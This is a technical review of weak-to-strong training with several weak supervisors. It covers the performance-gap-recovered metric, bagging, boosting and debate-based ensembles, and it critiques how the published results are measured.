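# Training a strong model on labels from several weaker models

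## Several weak supervisors and one strong student: the set-up and how success is measured

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a capable machine-learning model, the strong student, on labels produced by a less capable model, the weak supervisor. A weak label is a supervisor's prediction used as a training target. It can be hard, naming a single class, or soft, giving a probability for each class. AI safety researchers study this set-up as a stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves and will sometimes label the systems' work wrongly. It is a hopeful sign for such supervision if the student does the task better than its supervisor, and a bad sign if it merely reproduces the supervisor's mistakes.

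Most experiments use one weak supervisor, but human supervision rarely comes from one person. A smaller group of experiments trains the student on labels from several weak supervisors at once. These experiments mainly test whether the student outperforms its best supervisor, and whether more diverse supervisors bring out more of what the student can do. The results depend heavily on what researchers compare the student with, which varies between experiments.

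### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised the experiment at OpenAI in the form that later work follows. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. Run it on examples that it did not train on, and keep its predictions as weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
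3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels instead. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues took 22 public classification datasets, turned each into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers, and split it in half. They trained the small model on the true labels of one half, then trained the student on the small model's soft labels for the other half. They also used chess puzzles, where the weak label was the move to which the small model gave the highest probability, and a private dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Models that predict such preferences are called reward models, and developers use them to shape how a chatbot behaves.

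The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with true labels, 0 means it only matched its supervisor, and a negative value means it did worse.

A student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every error in them and have a PGR of zero, and with unlimited training data plain fine-tuning should produce such a student. PGR may still be positive because a large pretrained model may already represent the task well, so that the weak labels need only indicate which task to do, and because the supervisor's idiosyncratic errors may be harder to learn than the task itself. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller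 students did, although training pushed both towards agreement. The students still learned some of the errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over the end of training, but finding that point requires true labels.

The results are dated, since the models came from the GPT-4 family of 2023. On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and could pass 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On the preference data, it was usually around 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. The preference result is the discouraging one, because predicting human preferences is much closer to the supervision AI developers rely on than answering benchmark questions is.

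### The confidence loss, and what later replications found

Burns and colleagues also tried to stop the student from copying errors. Their confidence loss adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for holding to its own predictions:

$$L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between predicted probabilities and a target. The student's probability of "yes" on example $x$ is $f(x)$, and the weak label is $f_w(x)$. The term $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own hard prediction, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The experimenters set $t$ so that half the predictions in each batch were 1, which suits data with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The weight $\alpha$ rose from zero to 0.5 (0.75 for the largest students) over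 the first fifth of training.

The formula is equivalent to training on one blended target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 while the student's hard prediction is "no". With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target is 0.45, which is on the student's side of one half. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the target falls on the student's side in every disagreement, except that a completely certain weak label can produce a tie. The method therefore relies on the student's predictions being more accurate than the weak labels after some early training on those labels.

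With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a GPT-4 student trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training, and it did not work on the preference data.

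The positive PGR has held up better than the large benefit from the confidence loss. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3). PGR was above zero on all 21 language datasets that were hard enough to be informative. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a t-test, 0.079 on a rank test). EleutherAI pointed out that the original experiment also found little effect at these model sizes, so this is weak evidence against the method at larger scale. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) likewise reports only a slight improvement from the confidence loss, with $\alpha$ at 0.2.

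Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss. The untrained students averaged 75.1%. The supervisors averaged 4.1 points more than that, the trained students 7.4 more and the ceiling 11.2 more. The PGR calculated from these averages is about 0.46.

The student does not always outperform its supervisor. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and then had them label images with 19 kinds of corruption, much as a person might have to label unfamiliar material. A student given plain training on one supervisor's labels performed worse than that supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds.

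Preference data remained hard for methods that people tuned by hand. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference dataset, with a student of 4 billion parameters, and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days, and their best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. But when Wen and colleagues applied another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, to a production-scale model, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The gap can therefore be nearly closed for a small pair of models with one supervisor, but it is much less clear that the methods work in other settings.

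### Ways of combining supervisors

Nothing in the formulas above requires $f_w$ to be one model. Experimenters have put several supervisors in its place in five main ways.

Voting gives each example the class that most supervisors chose. Boosting trains supervisors one after another, with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and then combines them; *EnsemW2S* (2025) applies it to language models. Weighting gives some supervisors more influence than others. The experimenter fixes the weights beforehand or, as in the method of Jeon and colleagues, adjusts them while the student trains. Routing chooses one supervisor's label for each example. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) does this with specialists, which are supervisors competent in only part of the problem. Source tags keep the labels separate and add a marker to the student's input that identifies the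 supervisor behind each label.

Voting, boosting and weighting all combine the supervisors into a single labeller, called the aggregate. The aggregate may be more or less accurate than the best individual supervisor.

### Four tests of success

With one supervisor the minimum for success is obvious: the student should beat it. With several, a student can succeed in four different senses:

- It beats the aggregate, and so improves on the labels it trained on.
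- It beats the best single supervisor.
- It beats a student taught by the best single supervisor alone.
- It reaches the strong ceiling.

A student can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose three supervisors are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time. A student at 79.5% beats the majority vote but not the best supervisor. A student at 84% beats the majority vote and every supervisor, but if a student trained on the 80% supervisor's labels alone would have reached 86%, including the other two supervisors lowered the student's accuracy by two points.

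A student with several supervisors can also beat the single-supervisor student and still be worse than the best supervisor. This can happen when training on one supervisor leaves the student worse than that supervisor, as it did on the corrupted images. *EnsemW2S* reports a similar result. Students of the boosted ensemble did better than students of a single supervisor, but the ensemble itself performed about as well as a strong student trained on weak labels. Combining the supervisors helped, but it is harder to say what the strong student added.

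For a simple kind of student one can write the conditions down exactly. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider squared error and a student that learns linearly, for example by fitting a linear layer on top of a frozen model. In their main case the aggregate's error splits into a part that the student can represent, and therefore copies, and a part that it cannot represent, and therefore filters out. Call the sizes of these $I$ and $O$, and let $A$ be the error that the student would have after training on true labels. Then

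$$\text{student's error} = A + I, \qquad \text{aggregate's error} = I + O.$$

The student reaches its ceiling only if $I = 0$. It beats the aggregate only if $O > A$, and it beats the best single supervisor only if $A + I$ is smaller than that supervisor's error. None of these conditions implies another. For instance, if $A = 1$, $I = 2$ and $O = 3$, the student's error is 3 and the aggregate's is 5, so the student beats the aggregate but not a single supervisor with an error of 2.5. The formulas do not apply to most of the experiments, because fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, but the three tests are still independent, as the accuracy examples show.

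The theorem does not cover the comparison with a student taught by the best single supervisor alone. That comparison most directly tests whether using several supervisors was worth the extra effort. It is also the most inconvenient to make, because it requires another training run, as well as true labels to identify the best supervisor.

Reaching the strong ceiling is usually the most demanding of the four, but the ceiling is only the score of one model fine-tuned on a limited set of true labels. Goel and colleagues estimated that their students could have gone 14.1 points above the untrained level, instead of 11.2, by also absorbing what the supervisors knew and the students did not. A PGR above 1 is therefore possible. And if the supervisors' vote exceeds the ceiling, a student can reach the ceiling and still score below the vote.

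### PGR depends on the baseline

PGR is defined for a single supervisor, so using it with several requires choosing what counts as "the supervisor". Suppose again that the supervisors score 60%, 70% and 80%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 84%. For the last row of the table, suppose also that a student taught by the best supervisor alone scores 82%.

| Baseline | Its accuracy | PGR of the same student |
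|---|---|---|
| Weakest supervisor | 60% | 0.80 |
| Middle supervisor | 70% | 0.70 |
| Mean of the three supervisors' PGRs | n/a | 0.63 |
| Majority vote | 78.8% | 0.46 |
| Best single supervisor | 80% | 0.40 |
| Student taught by the best supervisor alone | 82% | 0.25 |

The student is the same in every row. Averaging its PGR over the supervisors gives 0.63, while measuring against the best supervisor gives 0.40. Both figures are correct, but the average makes the result look better than it should, because anyone who could identify the 80% supervisor would not have used the 60% one. When supervisors differ in strength, PGR against the best of them is more informative.

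A less accurate student can have a higher PGR if its supervisors were worse. On a dataset of satellite images, Jeon and colleagues report an accuracy of 29.46% and a PGR of 0.10 for their own method with three supervisors, compared with 28.70% and 0.13 for a version of Liu and Alahi's method. Both students have the same ceiling, so the second method's higher PGR probably comes from its lower baseline. That method trains each supervisor on a separate slice of the data, and its PGR implies that its supervisors averaged about 24% accuracy, while those in the first method averaged 26%.

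PGR is also sensitive to small changes in the student's score when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. On a set of medical exam questions in the same work, the supervisor scored 25.7% and the ceiling was 27.6%, so a student at 26.5% earned a PGR of about 0.43 for a gain of 0.8 points. Better supervisors increase this sensitivity because they narrow the gap. In the example above, one extra correct answer in a hundred adds 0.03 to PGR against the weakest supervisor and 0.10 against the best. The underlying metric also varies. EleutherAI computes PGR from the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, while most others use accuracy. PGR is therefore safer to read alongside the raw scores than on its own.

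### When a vote beats its best member

The case for using several supervisors usually begins with voting, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Assume yes-or-no questions, hard labels and supervisors whose errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are. For supervisors at 60%, 70% and 80% that gives

$$0.6 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.8 + 0.6 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.2 + 0.6 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.8 + 0.4 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.8 = 0.788,$$

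which is worse than the best supervisor alone. The same calculation for other sets, all with an average accuracy of 70%, looks like this:

| Supervisors | Majority vote | Best single supervisor | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | 78.4% | 70% | +8.4 |
| 65, 70, 75 | 78.5% | 75% | +3.5 |
| 60, 70, 80 | 78.8% | 80% | −1.2 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 83.7% | 70% | +13.7 |
| 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 84.0% | 80% | +4.0 |

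Spreading out the supervisors' accuracies around the same average slightly raises the accuracy of the majority vote, but it raises that of the best supervisor much more. With three supervisors spaced evenly around 70%, the best one becomes more accurate than the vote once it is about 8.7 points above the middle one. Differences in strength can therefore remove the benefit of voting, although a larger set of supervisors can restore it, as the last row shows.

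One fix is to give more accurate supervisors more weight. If errors are independent, the two possible answers are equally likely, and each supervisor errs equally often on both, the best weight for a supervisor with accuracy $p$ is its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the weights are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The two smaller weights sum to 1.25, so the weaker supervisors can never outvote the strongest, and the weighted vote always matches the strongest supervisor's label, with 80% accuracy. No other rule for combining these hard labels can do better, so the 60% and 70% supervisors contribute nothing to the aggregate. For accuracies of 65%, 70% and 75%, the weights are 0.62, 0.85 and 1.10. Any two supervisors outweigh the third, so the weighted vote is the same as the plain majority vote, with 78.5% accuracy.

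With soft labels, a weak supervisor can be more useful than this calculation suggests, because it may be confident only on the examples it gets right. Log-odds weights also require the supervisors' accuracies, which an experimenter without true labels has to estimate. Finally, the calculation assumes independent errors, and voting helps less when supervisors tend to fail on the same examples.

Most published experiments don't cover the third row of the table. They use copies of one model, models of similar accuracy, or specialists. In the main experiments of Jeon and colleagues, for example, the supervisors differ only in their random training seed. There is little evidence on supervisors of clearly different strengths, and a gain from voting among supervisors of similar accuracy is weak evidence about whether a 60% accurate supervisor is worth adding to an 80% accurate one.

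## Bagging and boosting GPT-2 supervisors

A student should learn more from weak labels with fewer mistakes, and combining several supervisors is one way to get them. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, were the first to test this directly, a few weeks after Burns and colleagues published the original experiment. They used the two classic ensemble methods, bagging and boosting. Their models came from the GPT-2 family, which OpenAI released in 2019, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but it is simple enough that we can compare the supervisor's improvement with the student's.

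Sang and colleagues used SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions. They turned each question into two examples, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer. The model had to judge whether the answer was right, so guessing scores 50%. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 of these examples with true labels, had them label another 10,000 for the student, and tested the models on 2,000 more. The supervisors were GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) or GPT-2 medium (355 million). The students were always larger than their supervisors, up to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion).

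### Bagging

Bagging trains several models separately, each on a slightly different version of the problem, and then lets them vote. It helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, so the experimenter has to introduce some variation. Sang and colleagues tried three sources of it:

- **Training data.** Each supervisor trains on a random subset of 4,000 to 8,000 examples, or on a bootstrap sample, which means 10,000 draws with replacement from the 10,000 examples.
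- **Features.** Each supervisor's classifier uses a random 10% to 70% of the numbers in GPT-2 medium's output layer.
- **Hidden layers.** Each supervisor's classifier reads a different intermediate layer of GPT-2 medium, from the 10th to the 24th.

They also tried hard and soft voting. Hard voting counts each supervisor's yes or no, while soft voting averages their probabilities, so a confident supervisor has more influence. If three supervisors give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the hard vote is "no", but the average is 0.57, so the soft vote is "yes".

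With resampled data, a vote of more than five supervisors generally beat a single one, but going beyond ten helped little. Larger random subsets improved accuracy up to about 7,000 examples, after which it levelled off or fell slightly. Bootstrap samples worked best. Sang and colleagues attribute this to using as much data as possible while keeping the models diverse, although each bootstrap sample contains only about 6,300 distinct examples. For feature subsets, 10% of the features was clearly too few, and larger proportions performed about the same as each other. The layer ensemble was most accurate with 13 members, using layers 10 to 22.

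They then trained students on labels from the best ensembles. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Supervisor | Its accuracy | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 small | 66.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| 17 GPT-2 small, bootstrap | 68.9 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| One GPT-2 medium | 69.4 | – | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 7 GPT-2 medium, bootstrap | 71.4 | – | 72.7 | 73.8 |
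| 13 layers of GPT-2 medium | 71.9 | – | 72.1 | 73.1 |

Bagging seventeen GPT-2 small models raised the supervisor's accuracy by 2.8 points over a single one. Training on the ensemble's labels instead of the single model's raised the medium student's accuracy by 1.9 points and the large student's by 1.2, but did not improve the XL student. All three students were more accurate than the single GPT-2 small but less accurate than the ensemble, although the large student was only 0.1 point short.

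With bagged GPT-2 medium supervisors, the students beat the aggregate by 1.3 and 2.4 points. Students trained on labels from a single GPT-2 medium beat their supervisor by more, 2.3 and 3.6 points. The lead shrank because bagging improved the supervisor by 2.0 points but the students by only 1.0 and 0.8.

Sang and colleagues suggest that the benefit shrinks as the student grows because the gap between supervisor and student becomes too wide. The GPT-2 small rows fit this explanation, but the GPT-2 medium rows show hardly any trend, and there are only two students to compare.

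The ensemble's own gain was also small. Seventeen supervisors that were each right 65% of the time and made independent errors would reach about 90% by majority vote. The actual ensemble reached 68.9%, so its members must have mostly been wrong on the same questions. This is expected, because every member started from the same pretrained model, and resampling the fine-tuning data doesn't add scientific knowledge the model lacks.

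A later test of equal-weight voting was also discouraging. *EnsemW2S* compares single Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with equal-weight votes among five such models on three question-answering datasets. The vote was better in six of twelve comparisons, by less than one point each time, and worse in the other six, by up to 5.4 points.

### The more accurate ensemble taught worse

In the last two rows of the table, the layer ensemble was half a point more accurate than the bootstrap ensemble, but its students were less accurate than the bootstrap ensemble's, by 0.6 points for the large student and 0.7 for XL.

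Sang and colleagues suggest that bootstrap sampling may have preserved more diversity among the supervisors, but they did not test this. They do not report how often the members of each ensemble were wrong on the same examples, which they could have measured without further training. They also use diversity to explain the opposite result, in which the layer ensemble was the more accurate supervisor. They attribute its accuracy to the large differences between layers, which they say made its members highly diverse. Both explanations could be true if the two kinds of diversity differ, but without a measurement, diversity can be used to explain either outcome.

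It is also unclear why diversity among the supervisors should matter to the student once their votes are combined. The student trains only on the combined labels, so diversity can affect it only by changing which examples are mislabeled or how confident the soft labels are. Li and Cai prove that, for linear students, more accurate combined labels can produce a worse student if more of their errors are ones that the student can represent.

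A larger discrepancy in the same table supports the view that a supervisor's accuracy does not fully predict how well its students do. Seventeen small models voting together scored 68.9% and one medium model scored 69.4%, but the medium model's students were better by 2.9 points (large) and 4.8 points (XL). The ensemble's errors seem to have harmed the students more than the medium model's errors did. The ensemble was also the larger supervisor, with about 2.1 billion parameters in total, more than the largest student.

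### Boosting

Sang and colleagues also tried two versions of boosting, in which the supervisors train in sequence. The first, AdaBoost, dates from the 1990s and works like this for yes-or-no questions, with the labels written as $+1$ and $-1$:

1. Give all $n$ training examples the same weight, $1/n$.
2. Train a supervisor $h_t$ on the weighted examples.
3. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. This is its weighted error, $\epsilon_t$.
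4. Give the supervisor a voting weight of $\alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t}$. A supervisor at chance level, with $\epsilon_t = 0.5$, gets zero.
5. Multiply the weight of each wrong example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and of each right one by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2. The final label is the sign of $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)$.

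Suppose the first supervisor has a weighted error of 30%. Step 5 makes each example it got wrong 2.33 times as heavy as each one it got right, so the wrong examples now carry half of the total weight. Reweighting produces this even split in every round, whatever the error was. The previous supervisor is therefore no better than chance on the reweighted data, and the next one can do well only by getting right some of the examples that its predecessor got wrong.

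Gradient boosting, the second version, fits each new model to the ensemble's remaining error. With squared error, if the true label is 1 and the ensemble predicts 0.7, the next model's target for that example is 0.3. The algorithm then multiplies the new model's output $h_t$ by a small step size $\nu$ and adds it to the ensemble's previous output $F_{t-1}$: $F_t = F_{t-1} + \nu h_t$.

Neither version helped the students reliably. Each ensemble below combines three GPT-2 small models.

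| Supervisor | Its accuracy | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 small | 68.5 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| AdaBoost | 68.6 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| Gradient boosting | 69.5 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 67.9 |

After AdaBoost, all three students were slightly worse than before. After gradient boosting, one was better, one was worse and one was unchanged. No student in this table beat its supervisor. The closest was the XL student that tied with a single GPT-2 small.

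The accuracies of the individual models show what went wrong:

| Method | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 68.5 | 63.8 | 52.0 | – | – |
| Gradient boosting | 69.2 | 68.9 | 66.8 | 62.0 | 54.2 |

The third AdaBoost model was barely better than guessing, so it could add little to the vote. If the voting weights had followed these accuracies, the first model would have outvoted the other two together, and the ensemble would have given the same labels as the first model alone. AdaBoost instead sets the weights from weighted training errors, but the outcome was almost the same, 68.6% against 68.5%, a difference of about two answers in 2,000.

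Sang and colleagues also plotted the training loss of the three AdaBoost models, and report that the second and third struggled to reduce their loss on the reweighted data. They attribute this to the extra weight making the later models focus on a minority of hard, unrepresentative examples at the expense of the task as a whole. The kind of task probably contributed too. Boosting works well when the errors of one simple model have a pattern that another simple model can learn. If GPT-2 small misjudges an answer about chemistry because it hasn't learned the relevant fact, giving that question more weight doesn't supply the fact, and learning one obscure fact helps little with questions about others.

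### How much of this is noise

Sang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. On 2,000 test examples, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of one percentage point from the choice of examples alone. Comparisons between two models on the same test set are somewhat more precise, but the students of the bootstrap and layer ensembles differ by only 12 correct answers for the large student and 14 for XL. The same ensemble's student did better at both sizes, which is mild evidence that the difference is real, although both sizes were trained on the same labels and tested on the same examples.

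A bigger worry is that the two baselines differ. A single GPT-2 small scores 66.1% in the bagging experiment and 68.5% in the boosting experiment, which was meant to replicate the set-up. Sang and colleagues don't explain the 2.4-point difference, which is almost as large as the gain from bagging seventeen models. Measured against the higher baseline, the bagged ensemble gained 0.4 points, its medium and large students gained 0.6 and 0.8, and its XL student lost 0.3. Comparing across experiments is also imperfect, but it shows that the benefit from bagging small models could be close to zero.

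They did not train any of the students on true labels, so the strong ceiling is unknown and PGR can't be calculated. A student stuck at 68.2% might have had several more points to gain or almost none.

### A second attempt at AdaBoost

The first version of *EnsemW2S*, from October 2024, reruns classical AdaBoost on SciQ with GPT-2 supervisors before moving to token-level boosting. The rerun covers ten rounds and ten supervisor-student pairs, with strong ceilings. This time the later models did not collapse. With GPT-2 small, the weighted training error stayed between about 27% and 35% in every round, well below the 50% at which a supervisor's vote gets no weight. Weighted training error is a different measure from the accuracies above, but errors this low mean that each new model learned something from the reweighted data. The rerun used a tuned learning rate, which may partly explain why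 the later models did not collapse.

The table gives five of the ten pairs. The third column is the average over the nine ensembles, which had between two and ten members.

| Supervisor and student | Student of one supervisor | Student of the ensemble, average | Student of the ensemble, best | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, medium | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-2 small, large | 59.1 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
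| GPT-2 small, XL | 62.0 | 65.0 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| GPT-2 medium, large | 62.6 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-2 large, Qwen1.5-1.8B | 74.9 | 74.1 | 76.6 | 84.2 |

Most students improved, and by more than in the earlier experiment. In the fourth row, the best student passed its ceiling by 0.4 points. But the charts in *EnsemW2S* show only the best of the nine ensembles for each pair, and nobody could pick that one without true labels. In the last row, the average result is a loss of 0.8 points, while the best is a gain of 1.7. *EnsemW2S* states that every ensemble beat the single supervisor, but six of the nine did not for this pair.

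The gains in the first two rows also look too large for the improvement in the labels. The boosted GPT-2 small ensembles averaged 62.1%, 1.1 points above the single model, while the students gained 3.6 and 5.3 points. Before boosting, these two students had scored about two points below their supervisor, so part of the gain may be due to an unusually poor baseline run.

Boosting helped less when the supervisors trained on easy questions and then labelled hard ones, a setup closer to the situation that worries safety researchers. With GPT-2 small as the supervisor, the XL and Qwen students did worse with each of the nine ensembles than with the single model.

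### Voting over repeated judgements

Sang and colleagues also tried voting with newer models and a different kind of supervisor, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with no training on the task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first wrote background knowledge for each question, which the supervisor read before judging the answer. A separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter model was the student. The background knowledge raised the supervisor's accuracy from 67.6% to 74.9% and the student's from 82.6% to 84.8%.

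They then added voting in two ways. One combined judgements read from the supervisor's last three layers, which scored 74.9%, 68.3% and 69.0%. In this rare case of voters with clearly different strengths, the majority vote scored 71.7%, 3.2 points below the best layer. It would have scored about 79% if the layers' errors had been independent, so shared mistakes hurt the vote more than the weaker layers' lower accuracy did.

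The other way was to run the whole procedure eleven times and combine the answers, which differed because the models sample their text at random. This raised the supervisor to 76.8%, but the student gained only 0.3 points, reaching 85.1%. Sang and colleagues think the runs were too similar, and propose instead combining models of similar size but different architectures.

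## Ensembles of supervisors that have read a debate

The bagged and boosted supervisors added little to one another, probably because they all started from the same pretrained model and so lacked the same knowledge. Giving each supervisor different information about the question it is labelling might help. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab) tried this by having supervisors read a debate between two copies of the strong model before labelling an example. In the most successful version, each supervisor read a different debate.

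Debate is an older proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides which is right. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so the judge can learn something even from systems it can't trust. Most experiments measure how often the judge picks the right answer, but Lang and colleagues used the judge's answers as weak labels.

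### From debate to weak labels

The supervisors are Qwen-7B models, with 7 billion parameters. Qwen-14B, which is twice the size, provides both the debaters and the student. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Randomly assign one side to each of two copies of Qwen-14B.
2. Run three turns of debate. The first debater argues for its side, the second argues for the other side and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
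3. Append the transcript to the question, and fine-tune Qwen-7B on these longer inputs with true labels. Do this four times to get four supervisors.
4. Have the supervisors label new questions, again with transcripts, and average their probabilities.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Qwen-14B on the averaged soft labels.

In step 3, the supervisors can learn from true labels which arguments to believe. This may matter because Sang and colleagues had earlier skipped this step and got worse labels with a debate than without one. Their small chat model was right 67.6% of the time without a debate, 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three. Its students also did slightly worse. In one example, the model correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the answer to a question about what organic chemists study, but accepted it after reading a debate in which one side argued that hydrogen is the most abundant element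 in living organisms. Sang and colleagues think such a small model couldn't handle the long, contradictory text.

The debates in the later experiment were not especially good either. Lang and colleagues print an example about whether electromagnets lift scrap iron. The second debater claims that they only hold it, and the first replies that they do lift it. Lang and colleagues call the reply a convincing rebuttal, but it adds no evidence. Student accuracy fell as the debates went from three turns to six, which Lang and colleagues attribute to Qwen-14B losing track of long transcripts.

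### Two kinds of ensemble

Lang and colleagues compare two ways of making the four supervisors differ. In a finetune ensemble, all four read the same transcript for a given question and differ only in the random seed used in fine-tuning. In a debate ensemble, each supervisor reads its own transcript, which the debaters produced with a different random seed.

They tested each on SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that requires common sense) and AnthropicHH (human preferences between chatbot replies). They used up to 20,000 examples from each dataset, half to train the supervisors and half to train the student. The first four rows below give the student's accuracy in per cent, with PGR in brackets.

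| Source of the student's labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, no debate | 91.5 (0.44) | 88.0 (0.51) | 88.2 (0.30) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| One supervisor, with debate | 91.7 (0.50) | 88.2 (0.56) | 88.4 (0.39) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Finetune ensemble | 91.8 (0.53) | 88.3 (0.59) | 88.4 (0.39) | 49.7 (0.45) |
| Debate ensemble | 92.6 (0.76) | 88.7 (0.69) | 88.8 (0.57) | 50.2 (0.70) |
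| *Supervisor's own accuracy, no debate* | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| *Strong ceiling* | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The PGR of 0.70 on AnthropicHH means only that the student moved from slightly below chance to chance. In the code that Burns and colleagues released, on which Lang and colleagues built theirs, each AnthropicHH example shows a single reply, and a coin flip decides whether it is the one people preferred or the one they rejected. Guessing therefore scores 50%. The supervisor scored below that, and the strong ceiling is only 50.8%. I would ignore this column, even though 0.70 is far higher than the PGR that Burns and colleagues got on preference data, or that Wen and colleagues got with hand-tuned methods, one of which trained the strong student to write critiques for its weak supervisor.

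On the other three datasets, the debate ensemble's students were on average 0.8 points more accurate than students of a single supervisor that read no debate. Of this gain, 0.2 points came from letting that supervisor read a debate, less than 0.1 from adding three more supervisors that read the same debate, and the remaining 0.5 from giving each supervisor its own debate.

These differences are small, and Lang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. On a SciQ test set of the size Sang and colleagues used, the debate ensemble's lead of 0.8 points over the finetune ensemble would be 16 answers out of 2,000. The debate ensemble came out ahead on all three datasets, but that would happen one time in eight if the two methods were equally good. The code from Burns and colleagues also comes with a caution that it gives results similar to the original ones when there are large gaps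 in model size and multiple seeds, and here the student was only twice the size of its supervisors.

### What the comparison isolates

Both ensembles contain four supervisors of the same size, trained on the same true labels and combined by the same average. If the debate ensemble's lead is real, it must therefore come from what its members read.

A simple model shows why this could matter. Suppose a supervisor's prediction on a question varies for two independent reasons: which debate it happened to read, with variance $\sigma_d^2$, and which fine-tuning seed it had, with variance $\sigma_s^2$. Averaging $k$ supervisors shrinks only the kind of variation that differs between them:

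$$\text{finetune ensemble: } \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{k}, \qquad \text{debate ensemble: } \frac{\sigma_d^2}{k} + \sigma_s^2.$$

The debate ensemble is less noisy than the finetune ensemble whenever $\sigma_d^2$ is larger than $\sigma_s^2$. If $\sigma_d^2 = 3$ and $\sigma_s^2 = 1$, a single supervisor has a total variance of 4, a finetune ensemble of four has 3.25 and a debate ensemble of four has 1.75. Neither ensemble removes mistakes that the supervisors make no matter what they read.

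The seed probably matters little here. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists three ways a seed can affect fine-tuning: the starting values of the new classification layer, the order of the training data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Even with all three, the gain from combining models that differ only in their seed tends to be marginal. The code from Burns and colleagues turns dropout off by default and always starts the classification layer at zero, so the seed affects little besides the selection and order of the data. Lang and colleagues used the code's default settings, so the members of their finetune ensemble may have been nearly identical.

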